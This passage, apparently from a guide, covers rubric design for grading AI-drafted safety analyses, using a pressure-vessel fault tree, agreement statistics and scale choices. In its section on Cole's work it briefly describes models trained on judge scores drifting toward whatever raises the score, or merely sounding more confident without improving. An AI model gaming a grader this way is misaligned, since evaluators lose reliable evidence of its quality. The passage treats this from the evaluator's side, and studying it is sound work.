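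For two parts with scores $x_A$ and $x_B$, splitting them into separate criteria gives $(x_A + x_B)/2$, and bundling them into one gives $x_A \times x_B$. The results differ only when exactly one part is right, in which case splitting gives 0.5 and bundling gives 0. So the evaluator only has to decide how useful a half-right answer is to its user. The sensor and the controller belong in separate criteria because a tree with only one of them is still a useful start for an engineer who will add the other.

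Splitting bundled criteria can change scores considerably. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split the bundled criteria in a medical benchmark and had AI judges regrade the same responses. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations it affected. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because a response that met one alternative had earned full credit before the split and only part of it afterward.

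The ranking of the six models did not change. Bundling may therefore matter little to evaluators who only want to rank models, at least when the gaps between models are as wide as they were here, but it does matter to those who want to know whether a model meets a fixed standard.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled criteria, but they concede that an author may have intended the bundle. This matters in safety work because splitting the hoist criterion would raise a draft's score without making the draft any safer. Splitting alternatives can also be wrong. If either of two protective devices is acceptable, a draft shouldn't lose half a mark for choosing only one.

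It is also not always obvious which criteria are bundled. Five AI judges flagged between 11% and 30% of the benchmark's criteria as bundled. They agreed far more on whether a response met a criterion, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.74 and 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

### The judgement moves into the threshold

A yes-or-no criterion still involves judgement, but the rubric writer exercises much of it in advance, for example by choosing a tolerance that lets raters agree. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls criteria ungrounded if they require raters to verify something without giving them what they need to do so, such as accepted variants, tolerances or decision rules.

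Take the failure probability of the trip. The correct value is $p^* = 0.029701$, and the criterion accepts a draft's value $p$ if

$$\frac{|p - p^*|}{p^*} \le 0.05 .$$

One draft gives 0.03116, which is 4.9% too high, and scores 1. Another gives 0.03122, which is 5.1% too high, and scores 0. These values correspond to one rupture in about 32,090 years and one in about 32,030 years. No engineer would treat the two vessels differently, but the second draft gets the same 0 as Draft A, whose value is wrong by a factor of about 30,000.

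Two raters with calculators would agree on all three scores. Their agreement would show that the criterion is clear, but the 5% limit could still be wrong.

A sensible way to choose the limit is to consider the answers drafts are likely to give. Many engineers would use the standard shortcut of adding the three component probabilities to get 0.03, which is 1% too high and good enough for most purposes. Draft B's value is 33% too low because of its omission. Any tolerance between 2% and 30% accepts the shortcut and rejects the omission, so the exact figure within that range hardly matters here, but a tolerance of 0.5% would reject both. Some drafts will occasionally fall close to the limit, so a rater should record the size of the error along with the 0 or 1.

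The direction of an error can matter more than its size. A value that is too low makes the vessel look safer than it is, so the evaluator might allow 20% above the correct value but only 5% below it.

Unstated thresholds cause disagreement even when raters agree on the facts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai law exam that was marked by three examiners and three AI judges. They agreed on which citation the candidate had left out but disagreed on how many marks the answer deserved, which the regulations did not specify. One examiner was strict, two were generous, and the AI judges gave marks in between. The same split appeared on all three contested answers to that question.

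A yes-or-no criterion can still depend on an unstated threshold if it uses a word such as "readable". Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *DiagramIR*, wrote yes-or-no criteria for geometry diagrams and tried to make them unambiguous. AI judges that saw the drawing and its code agreed well with people on whether labels belonged to the right elements (kappa 0.76 to 0.79). Their agreement with people on whether elements were large enough to be "readable" was close to chance (kappa −0.02 to 0.10). Specifying a minimum text height in millimetres would probably have improved it.

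### When a program can replace the rater

A program can check any criterion that depends on something measurable. Kumar and colleagues had a language model translate each diagram's code into a structured list of shapes and ran fixed rules on the list. With GPT-4.1, these rules agreed with people much better than the AI judge did on whether the diagram fitted its frame (0.57 against 0.18) and whether elements overlapped (0.49 against 0.06). The AI judge did better on whether angle labels were right (0.79 against 0.69), a criterion that is hard to express as a rule.

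A program can easily check the logic of a fault tree. The pressure vessel has five basic events, each of which either happens or doesn't, so there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations. For each one, the program can work out whether the draft tree gives a rupture and compare the result with that of the correct tree. The tree's layout doesn't affect the result. Draft A is wrong in 6 combinations and Draft B in 1, so both fail a strict check.

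Draft A would score 81% if graded by the percentage of combinations it gets right. That sounds tolerable only because most combinations involve either no overpressure or a working relief valve. Someone also has to tell the program that a draft's "pressure transmitter" is the same component as the reference tree's "sensor".

Other tasks have no single correct answer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks with 473 gradable items. Infinitely many controllers could keep a stirred tank at the right temperature, so the benchmark simulates the design and measures properties such as how far the system overshoots its target and how quickly it settles. It then returns a pass or fail for the whole design, a score from 0 to 100, and a log.

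A simulation covers only the conditions included in it. Guo and colleagues say that qualified experts must still assess any design meant for safety-critical use. They also report that models sometimes failed to follow the required output format, which can prevent a program from evaluating the design.

Geometry checks work in a similar way. In *MUSE*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write code for 106 objects such as chairs and tables. The researchers' programs check that solids are closed, surfaces are properly formed, no part intersects itself and separate parts don't overlap. They also check whether the right parts are present and connect properly, while an AI judge assesses function from drawings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote code that ran for 99% of the objects, but only 58% passed everything. Checking only whether the code ran would have missed most of the failures.

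These programs have their own thresholds. The detector recognises a rectangular joint only if the facing surfaces are no more than 3 mm apart and within 1 degree of parallel. A looser joint counts as missing rather than badly fitted, and is left out of the average gap error. That may be why MiniMax-M2.7 had the smallest average error, 0.20 mm, although it scored only about 2 out of 100 for making the right types of joint. GPT-6 Astra scored 74, with an average error of 0.33 mm. Dong and colleagues suggest that MiniMax-M2.7's joints were simpler and easier to fit.

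Andy, a mechanical engineer, wrote 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks for each of two lathe parts. Some cover the order of operations, such as rough cuts before finishing cuts, and others cover whether dimensions fall within machining tolerances. A plan's score is the percentage of checks it passes. He found that a plan scoring 95% usually contained a mistake that would ruin the part. But some failed checks were harmless, such as choosing a four-jaw chuck, which holds the part just as well as a three-jaw one and only takes longer to set up. A machinist has to read the failed checks because the score doesn't separate harmless failures from ones that would ruin the part.

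All these checks miss whatever their developers did not model. MUSE does not test whether anyone could assemble the parts in a workable order, whether the material is suitable or whether a chair would hold a person's weight. Nobody has built its reference designs. In the pressure vessel example, deposits in a shared pipe could block the relief valve and the sensor together, and finding that pipe takes someone who knows the plant. A program that compared all 32 combinations would still give a perfect score to a tree with the right logic.

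## Choosing how many levels a criterion should have

A program that checks all 32 combinations of events gives the same answer every time, but people and AI judges disagree. How often they disagree depends partly on how many levels the rubric allows. On the criterion "the tree shows how the trip can fail", Drafts A and B both fail if there are two levels, A because it has a wrong gate and B because it has no controller. With a third level, "partly met", one rater might give both drafts 0.5 while another gives both 0. The extra level lets raters record more about a draft, but also gives them more to disagree about.

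Nearly all measurements of this trade-off come from outside safety engineering, mostly from tests of chatbots and AI research assistants. Comparing them requires knowing what their agreement figures mean.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of judgements on which two raters give the same answer. It can look excellent when nearly everything passes. Suppose two raters each judge 100 drafts on one criterion. Both pass 90 and both fail 2. Each rater also fails 4 drafts that the other passes, so they agree on 92% of the drafts.

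Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same pass rate but handed out the passes at random. Here each rater passes 94 drafts and fails 6, so

$$p_e = 0.94^2 + 0.06^2 \approx 0.887, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29 .$$

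The low figure should concern an evaluator who wants to know which drafts are unsafe. Of the 10 drafts that at least one rater failed, both raters failed only 2, so their lists of unsafe drafts would be quite different.

Kappa also depends on the mix of drafts. If the same two raters had agreed on 46 passes and 46 fails, their agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of chatbots' long-term memory, three people independently answered yes or no to 100 criteria. Each pair agreed on 93% to 95% of them, with a kappa of 0.86 to 0.90. Those figures imply that chance agreement was about 50%, so yes and no were about equally common there too. As AI systems improve and most drafts pass most criteria, kappa can fall even though the raters are as careful as before. It therefore helps to report both kappa and the number of failures that both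 raters found.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is too harsh for a scale with several levels. Two raters who give a draft 4 and 5 out of 5 nearly agree, whereas 1 and 5 is a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account. In its most common form it squares the gap between the two ratings:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the ratings}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}} .$$

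In quadratically weighted kappa, a gap of one level between two raters' scores counts as 1 and a gap of four levels counts as 16. With only two levels, weighted and ordinary kappa are identical.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, including scores from more than two raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}} .$$

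Suppose one rater gives three drafts 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous one gives them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the scores rise together. The ICC is only 0.67, because it divides the variance between drafts (1) by the sum of that variance and the variance between raters (0.5). If a draft needs a 4 to pass, the second draft fails with the first rater and passes with the other, so the ICC is the more useful figure.

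### Two levels against three

The best-known comparison of two-level and three-level scoring tested deep research agents, AI systems that search the web in many steps and write long reports. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people with technical backgrounds write 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity answered the questions in 303 reports. Nine expert annotators supplied the reference judgements, and three AI judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

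The researchers measured agreement between the judges and the people with macro F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the people agreed when the judge gave that label with how often the judge agreed when the people gave it. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For the 100 drafts above, F1 is 0.96 for "pass" and 0.33 for "fail", so macro F1 is only 0.65.

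| AI judge | Macro F1, two levels | Macro F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.57 |

The ranges cover the three agents. Scoring with two levels did better for every judge and every agent, by 0.16 to 0.22. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without better separating good reports from bad ones.

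The averages of 0.73 for two levels and 0.55 for three are not directly comparable, though, because a judge who guessed at random between equally common labels would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, much as kappa does, the averages become about 0.46 and 0.32. Two levels are still ahead, but by less. This correction is rough, because the labels were probably not equally common. The agents' overall scores rose by only 6 to 8 percentage points when partial verdicts earned half marks, which suggests that "partially satisfied" was a fairly rare label. Macro F1 gives a rare, difficult label a third of the weight in the three-level score.

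The other problem is that the researchers created the two-level labels by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" in the three-level verdicts, rather than by asking anyone a yes-or-no question. Merging can remove a disagreement, since a judge who chose "partially" and a person who chose "not" now match, but it can't create one. Percent agreement therefore has to rise or stay the same, whatever the quality of the judgements. Raters given only two options might also have judged differently, for instance by passing some of the reports they had called partial.

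*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how merging levels affects measured agreement when the ratings themselves stay the same. The study tested whether chatbots misuse stored facts about a user, and an AI judge rated how bad each misuse was from 1 to 5. On 52 responses in which facts might leak into an unrelated topic, the judge and a human annotator gave the same rating 54% of the time. When the researchers counted any rating of 3 or more as a failure, agreement rose to 79%, but kappa fell from 0.63 (weighted, on the five levels) to 0.57 (ordinary, on the merged labels). On 50 responses that might flatter the user's beliefs, agreement rose from 54% to 78% while kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.54. The rise in percent agreement is not evidence that merging improved the ratings, and the drops in kappa do not prove that it made them worse, because weighted and ordinary kappa treat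 near misses differently.

The result on research reports still suggests, more narrowly, that people and AI judges do not share an understanding of "partially satisfied" when the rubric leaves it undefined. An evaluator who plans to let an AI judge award half marks should check how often it gives them in cases where an expert would.

A fair test would have two groups of raters score the same artefacts, one using a form with two options and the other a form with three, and compare each group's agreement beyond chance. None of the studies here did this.

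Sharma and colleagues also varied the wording of the criteria. Adding a few short examples to each one, such as the name of a relevant policy or study, raised agreement by 1 to 3 points with two levels and by 3 to 4 points with three. When a language model rewrote and expanded the criteria, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points with two levels and by 15 to 19 with three. Agreement on the expanded two-level criteria was 0.51 to 0.56, little better than guessing and about the same as on the original criteria with three levels. The researchers suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. A poorly worded yes-or-no criterion can evidently be as unreliable as a graded one, so reducing the number of levels without testing the wording may not improve reliability.

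### Longer scales

Other researchers have compared longer scales with one another, and some of their results favour several levels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six existing benchmarks, whose tasks ranged from comparing the meaning of two sentences to judging open-ended answers. The students used all three scales in random order. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

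| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0 to 5 scale, but only slightly, and not for every task. The 0 to 100 scale did better for sentence similarity (ICC 0.93 against 0.91), and the 0 to 10 scale did better for open-ended answers (0.57 against 0.52). The task affected agreement far more than the scale did, since the ICC on the 0 to 5 scale alone ranged from 0.52 to 0.91.

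This is weaker evidence for five or six levels than it appears, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Someone who scores in tenths has 51 possible values between 0 and 5. The study tested the effect of the range of numbers more than the number of levels, and it did not include a scale with two or three levels. The main figures also compare averages over 12 people and six models. Individual models agreed less well with the students, with an ICC between 0.60 and 0.82 on the 0 to 5 scale.

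Li and colleagues found that the items people and models scored very differently tended to depend on a few specific details, such as one factual claim, so a model that missed the detail had nothing else to correct its score. Fault trees often depend on such details too. A judge who overlooks the gate in Draft A sees nine good items and has no reason to mark the draft down on any scale.

In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues had three AI judges rate 30 responses on whole-number scales of five to ten points. All three judges gave the same rating 40% of the time with five points, 33% with seven and 13% with ten. The researchers chose five points for their main ratings. For the simpler question of whether the chatbot had used the relevant facts, they chose three, because people in a pilot had found finer distinctions hard to confirm.

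Exact agreement almost has to fall as a scale gets longer, however. A fairer comparison is the spread of the judges' ratings relative to the length of the scale. This spread was 0.073 with five points and 0.088 with ten, a much smaller difference than in exact agreement, though the five-point scale still came out best. No people took part in this test, and with only 30 responses, one more case of agreement changes the agreement rate by over 3 percentage points.

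Long scales can work if near agreement is enough. In *UTILMEM* (2026), another test of chatbot memory, two AI judges scored 1,717 answers from 1 to 10. Their scores were within one point of each other on 83% of the answers and within two points on 94%. That may be close enough for comparing average scores, but it is a problem if 7 passes and 6 fails. The two judges, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, were also closely related models and may well make the same mistakes.

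Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats each observed score as the result of a hidden quality, here the quality of a chatbot's reply, and of the properties of the question that measures it. From this the researchers estimated reliability, the share of variation in the estimated quality that reflects real differences and not uncertainty:

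$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the quality estimates}}{\text{variance of the quality estimates} + \text{average uncertainty}} .$$

Seven AI judges rated dialogue for naturalness, coherence and how engaging it was. Reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale, from 0.90 to 0.95 on a five-point scale, and from 0.81 to 0.97 on a seven-point scale. Going from five points to seven therefore brought no consistent gain and sometimes lowered reliability.

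This study and the one on research reports, where fewer levels did better, measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Choi and colleagues tested whether a judge consistently separates better replies from worse ones, even after small changes to its instructions such as typing errors and synonyms. They did not test whether people would agree with the ratings on the five-point scale. A judge could be very consistent while ranking fault trees by how tidy they look. More levels also let a judge express differences that a short scale hides, which improves reliability as long as the judge can see those differences.

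More detailed instructions helped in a different way, making the ratings steadier when the researchers altered the wording but hardly changing how well the judges separated good replies from bad. So better instructions and more levels are not substitutes for each other.

In *Autorubric*, a software framework for AI judges, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn against treating any format as best for everything. They tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with six criteria. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria it matched only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Despite its higher exact agreement, factual accuracy had a lower kappa (0.64) than naturalness, a graded criterion with a weighted kappa of 0.72.

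Rao and Callison-Burch recommend two levels where there is a defensible threshold and several where the quality comes in degrees. They do not conclude that graded criteria are better. They had only one yes-or-no criterion, so its result might be due to its subject rather than its format, and the two kinds of kappa are not strictly comparable.

For the pressure vessel, that advice decides most of the rubric. Whether the fault tree includes sensor failure should be scored yes or no, because a "partly includes" level would only cause arguments. Three levels make sense for the justification for assuming independent failures. A draft might omit the assumption, state it, or state it and explain why no single cause could disable both the relief valve and the trip, and an evaluator can describe each of these levels in a sentence. A rubric should not offer both a 3 and a 4 if nobody can write down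 how they differ.

### Where raters disagree

Clear descriptions can make graded scores very consistent. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that remember their users, two experts independently rated 120 items and reached a weighted kappa of 0.93. The sample was balanced across the levels, which tends to raise kappa, but 0.93 is still far above what most studies report. Three of four AI judges reached 0.78 to 0.80 against the experts' settled ratings. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did worse on one rubric, the one for text an assistant passes to its tools. The researchers attribute this to answers that covered only part of what they should, which left more room for interpretation.

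Raters are likely to disagree about partly correct work because they can score it too high or too low, and they have to decide how to weigh its strengths against its faults. With an excellent draft, a rater's error can only lower the score, and with a hopeless one it can only raise it.

Some evidence from technical work comes from reverse engineering, which involves working out what a program does from its machine code alone, for example because it is malware. In *Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated AI output for three such tasks from 1 to 5, with 411 samples per task. The experts first rated ten samples per task together to agree on the standard. Even so, their ratings differed by two points or more on 73 function names, 105 summaries of code and 76 cleaned-up versions of code, or 18% to 26% of the samples. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa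 that works for more than two raters, was 0.80 for the names, 0.71 for the summaries and 0.66 for the cleaned-up code.

Raters had the greatest number of large disagreements over summaries, which also had the highest average score (2.81) and the most even spread of scores. Function names had the lowest average (2.42) and the greatest number of poor scores. Raters may therefore disagree more about middling work than about plainly bad work. This is weak evidence, because the tasks also differ in other ways, and a summary can be right or wrong in more ways than a short name.

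The wording of the scale suggests why an expert might hesitate in the middle. A 4 meant the output was mostly correct, with only minor deviations that would not mislead. A 3 meant it was partly correct and helpful but had deviations that could mislead. Because such an output is both helpful and potentially misleading, a rater who values the help leans towards 4, and one who worries about the misleading part leans towards 2.

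AI judges had a related problem. They tended to give plausible but unsupported function names a 3 or 4. In safety work, that would give partial credit to the sort of error a reader is least likely to notice. A middle grade makes it easy for the judge to avoid choosing between pass and fail, though a judge fooled by a plausible name might still pass it on a two-level scale.

### What merging levels loses

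Removing the middle grade because it causes so much trouble has a drawback that does not appear in the agreement figures. Suppose an evaluator scores 100 fault trees from each of two versions of a model on how well each tree represents the trip.

| | Fully met | Partly met | Not met | Average with half marks | Pass rate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.65 | 40% |
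| New version | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.45 | 40% |

Merging "partly met" into "not met" makes the two versions look the same, even though the new one is much worse. An engineer would now have to redraw forty trees that could have been repaired in the old version.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, describes the loss mathematically. Imagine that an AI judge forms a hidden score $S$ for each answer and reports a pass if $S$ is above a cut-off $\tau$. Now suppose that all the hidden scores move away from the cut-off, or towards it, in proportion to their distance:

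$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau), \qquad d > 0 .$$

No score crosses the cut-off, so no verdict changes. With $\tau = 70$ and $d = 2$, a score of 80 becomes 90 and still passes, and a score of 50 becomes 30 and still fails. If the judge also reports "partly met" for scores between 40 and 70, the answer that scored 50 drops from "partly met" to "not met", and the evaluator can see that something has changed.

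Cole proved that if the scores follow a normal distribution, one extra cut-off is enough to reveal any such stretch. He then tested this on AI judgements of answers to mathematics and science problems, stretching the scores for one criterion at a time. With seven criteria for each subject, this gave 14 cases, all of which were invisible after merging but visible with three grades. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect a stretch of 1.5 times at least 96.5% of the time, if the tester knew the exact distribution of grades before and after the stretch.

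This matters most when developers use a judge's scores to train a model, which is the situation Cole has in mind. Training pushes the model towards whatever raises its score, and developers cannot notice harmful changes that leave every verdict the same. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades: 0, 0.5 and 1.

Adding more grades may not help when a model's answers look better on every criterion without being better, for example because it has learned a more confident style. The grades can then change exactly as they would if the answers had really improved. Cole constructed two models whose implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points but whose grades had the same distribution across all 2,187 possible combinations. No finer scale would have separated them. The evaluator needs evidence other than the grades, which for a fault tree could come from the program that compares all 32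 combinations.

The stretches were artificial, and Cole found no perfectly hidden change of this second kind when he searched models from ordinary training. His model of improvement also failed on a set of medical questions, and nobody compared the judge's grades with human grades. None of this affects the basic point that an evaluator can merge three grades into two later but cannot recover the original three from two.

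### What a middle grade can hide

The middle grade is worth keeping only if it means something definite. In *Enginuity*, Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models on engineering diagrams from US military repair manuals. For one task, a domain expert wrote 60 questions about 12 diagrams and their parts tables, asking, for example, which hardware to replace during assembly. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 (completely wrong or a refusal to answer) to 5 (correct and complete).

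The models averaged between 2.6 and 3.2. Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues report that the models usually found the right region of the diagram but missed quantities or misread part names. A middling score can therefore reflect either an omission or a false statement. Suppose a question asks for a bolt's part number and how many the job needs. One answer gives the right part number but omits the quantity, and another gives the right quantity but the wrong part number. Each is half right and might get a 3. With the first, the mechanic has to go back to the parts table, but with the second, the mechanic may put the wrong bolt in an engine. The researchers warn that confident errors in part numbers could lead to faulty installation and accidents.

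The lowest score is also ambiguous, since a refusal and a completely wrong answer both get a 1. Averaging hides further differences, since a model that always scores 3 and one that alternates between 1 and 5 both average 3. With only 60 questions, the averages were also too uncertain to rank the models.

On the criterion "the tree shows how the trip can fail", a rater could fairly give both drafts for the pressure vessel 0.5, because each is partly right. But Draft A's rupture frequency is far more misleading than Draft B's. A score for "partly met" measures how much of the work is right, when the user needs to know how the remaining faults will affect the result.

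One remedy is to ask the rater for a description and attach the number afterwards. Autorubric supports such criteria, with named options in no particular order and a fixed value for each. The options for the trip could be as follows.

| Option | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 1 | Correct tree |
| Something missing, nothing shown is false | 0.5 | Draft B |
| Something shown is false | 0 | Draft A |
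| No trip in the tree | 0 | – |

The last two options have the same score but are recorded separately, so an engineer can see which drafts contain an error that needs finding. Raters no longer have to weigh five correct parts against one wrong gate, because a single false connection determines which option they choose. A draft with both a gap and a false statement goes under "something shown is false". The original rubric's separate yes-or-no criteria are easier for the rater, but the single criterion keeps the user's main question in one place.

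### Collecting grades and fixing the cut-off first

An evaluator who needs a clear verdict can still use graded scores. Raters can record the grades, and the evaluator can then convert them to passes and fails using a rule written before anyone saw the results. PersistBench does this for its main ratings. To rate whether a chatbot used the relevant facts, the researchers recorded three levels but counted partial use as a failure. The verdict is as strict as in a yes-or-no test, but the record still separates partial use from none.

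The order matters because the choice of cut-off can decide the result. Suppose model A's drafts get 40 fives, 10 fours and 50 ones on a five-point scale where 5 is best, and model B's get 30 fives, 50 fours and 20 ones. Model A wins by 40 to 30 if only a 5 passes, but model B wins by 80 to 50 if a 4 also passes. Anyone who chooses the cut-off after seeing these scores therefore also chooses the winner, perhaps unintentionally.

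The cut-off should depend on what the user will do with the artefact. On the criterion for the trip, 0.5 is enough for an engineer who will check and complete the tree, but a manager who reads only the rupture frequency needs a 1. The evaluator can fix both cut-offs in advance and apply them to the same grades. Draft B then passes for the engineer but fails for the manager, and Draft A fails for both.

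It also helps to write the scale so that raters can recognise the difference between the levels on either side of the cut-off. On the reverse engineers' scale, a sensible cut-off is between 4 and 3, since faults in a 4 would not mislead anyone and faults in a 3 could. Experts can argue with evidence about whether an output's faults could mislead someone. On a scale from "poor" to "excellent", each rater would have their own idea of what separates a 3 from a 4.

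Raters can still disagree about responses near a cut-off. Of the 52 PersistBench responses rated for leaked facts, 20 were failures and 32 were acceptable by the human annotator's ratings. The AI judge caught 17 of the 20 failures and wrongly flagged 8 of the 32 acceptable responses. The researchers prefer false alarms to missed failures, because missing a failure is worse than checking a response needlessly. That seems right for a safety analysis too, although 3 missed failures in 20 would be far too many if nobody else were going to check the responses. Counts like these are more informative than agreement on the original five levels, because they describe the decision the evaluator will make. These counts rely on a single annotator, and an evaluator with more money would want several.

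Raters who know where the cut-off is may also adjust their grades, for example by raising a 3 to a 4 because they think a draft deserves to pass. Hiding the cut-off would prevent this, but that is hard when the scale itself describes which faults are tolerable. Asking raters for a short reason with each grade is probably more practical.

The evaluator has to choose the scale and the cut-off together, because a 3 out of 5 is not necessarily the same as a 6 out of 10. When Li and colleagues had the same language models score open-ended answers on both scales and converted the results to a common range, the intraclass correlation between a model's two sets of scores averaged only 0.73, compared with about 0.94 for sentence similarity. So a cut-off that works on one scale may be too strict or too lenient on another, especially for tasks that need the most judgement.

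A cut-off may turn out to be wrong, for example if engineers keep finding serious faults in drafts that passed. The evaluator can then set a new cut-off for future drafts and use the stored grades to recalculate the old results. This recalculation would be impossible if the raters had recorded only passes and fails.

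## Combining criteria into a verdict

A cut-off turns the grades on one criterion into passes and fails, but a draft has to satisfy many criteria, so the evaluator also needs a rule for combining them into one result. The table applies seven such rules to the same raters' findings on the two pressure vessel drafts. Draft A joins the parts of the trip with the wrong logic gate. Draft B leaves out the controller, which it discloses, and assumes independent failures without stating so. In the table, "the logic" means criteria 7 and 8, which cover how the tree connects its events.

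| Rule | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the strict scores | 9 | 8 |
| Add up graded scores, with half a point each for the wrong logic gate and the admitted gap | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Subtract half a point for each false statement | 8.5 | 8 |
| Subtract 3 points for each false statement | 6 | 8 |
| Limit the total to 6 if the logic is wrong | 6 | 8 |
| Set the total to 0 if the logic is wrong | 0 | 8 |
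| Pass only a draft that meets every criterion | Fail | Fail |

Draft A makes the vessel look about 30,000 times safer than it is, yet it ranks first under the first three rules. Draft B ranks first under the next three. Researchers use all these kinds of rules to score AI output, but the examples below come from software, business, medicine, first aid and general computer tasks, and none come from safety engineering.

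### Sums and weights

In a weighted sum, criterion $i$ has a score $x_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the result is

$$S = \frac{w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n} .$$

With equal weights and strict scores, $S$ is the share of criteria that the draft meets. Draft A loses one point for the criterion it fails, the same as it would for a missing unit. Half marks raise both totals by half a point and leave the order unchanged. Scoring each criterion strictly therefore does not stop the more dangerous draft from ranking first.

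Weights can reverse the order of the drafts. If criterion 8 has weight $w$ and the others have weight 1, Draft A gets $9/(9+w)$ and Draft B gets $(7+w)/(9+w)$, so Draft B leads when $w$ is greater than 2. With a weight of 3, the scores are 75% and 83%, but 75% still looks acceptable for a tree with a useless result. Draft A falls below 50% only when the weight is more than 9. With a weight of 100, Draft A gets 8% and Draft B gets 98%, but faults on the other criteria, such as the missing controller, then hardly affect the score.

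### Gates

An all-met pass avoids this problem because failing any criterion fails the draft. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide which attempts by an AI agent are good enough to train on. An AI judge inspects the files the agent leaves behind, and the researchers keep an attempt only if it passes every required criterion and reaches any separate quality threshold. In the paper's example, a summed score would miss that an agent booked the right flight but didn't update the schedule and the budget. The rule suits that purpose because the agent makes five attempts at each task, so losing a nearly complete one matters little. It is less suited to choosing between Drafts A and B, because it fails both without showing that one is far more dangerous.

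A gate applies the all-met rule only to the criteria that matter most. If $G$ is the set of gates, the score is

$$S_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the draft fails any criterion in } G, \\ S & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With gates on criteria 7 and 8, Draft A scores 0 and Draft B keeps its 8.

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, makes the fullest case for this kind of rule. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an offer to buy a company, in which the obvious reading of the situation leads to the wrong analysis. Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria, in three groups of five: mandatory, good to have, and ideal. If $g$ and $i$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the output meets, then

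$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the output fails any mandatory criterion,} \\ 0.40 + 0.35\,g + 0.25\,i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Maloo argues that "domain expertise is conjunctive", meaning that expert work is good only if several things are right at once. A financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm even if the rest reads well. One task asks for a performance improvement plan for an engineer who once sued a former employer. If one of the plan's five goals depends on his colleagues, he can later tell a court that they refused to cooperate, even if the other four goals are sound.

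The results give some support for scoring the mandatory criteria separately. Outputs that failed the gate still met about half of the other criteria. Outputs from the two leading models that passed it scored about 83% on average, which by the formula means they met roughly 70% of the other criteria. Thorough, well-presented work was therefore only a modest sign that a model had understood the problem. Adding up all the criteria would have given the failed outputs considerable credit for such work.

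The argument applies better to some safety engineering artefacts than to others. It fits a fault tree used to calculate a rupture frequency, because the calculation depends on every logic gate and one wrong gate spoils the result. It fits a list of hazards less well. If 19 of 20 hazards are correct and one is nonsense, engineers can still act on the 19, but a pass/fail criterion on each entry would reject the whole list. Such a criterion would make more sense for a claim about the whole list, such as "no other hazards exist".

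A badly worded criterion also does more harm as a gate than as one item in a sum. Under the original wording of criteria 7 and 8, the equally correct layout with one OR gate at the top would lose two points in a sum, but would score zero if the criteria were gates. Criterion 7 therefore needs the same kind of rewriting as criterion 8 before it is used as a gate.

However, gates prevent one mistake from being counted several times. With a gate on the logic, Draft A scores 0 no matter how many criteria its error breaks.

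### Caps

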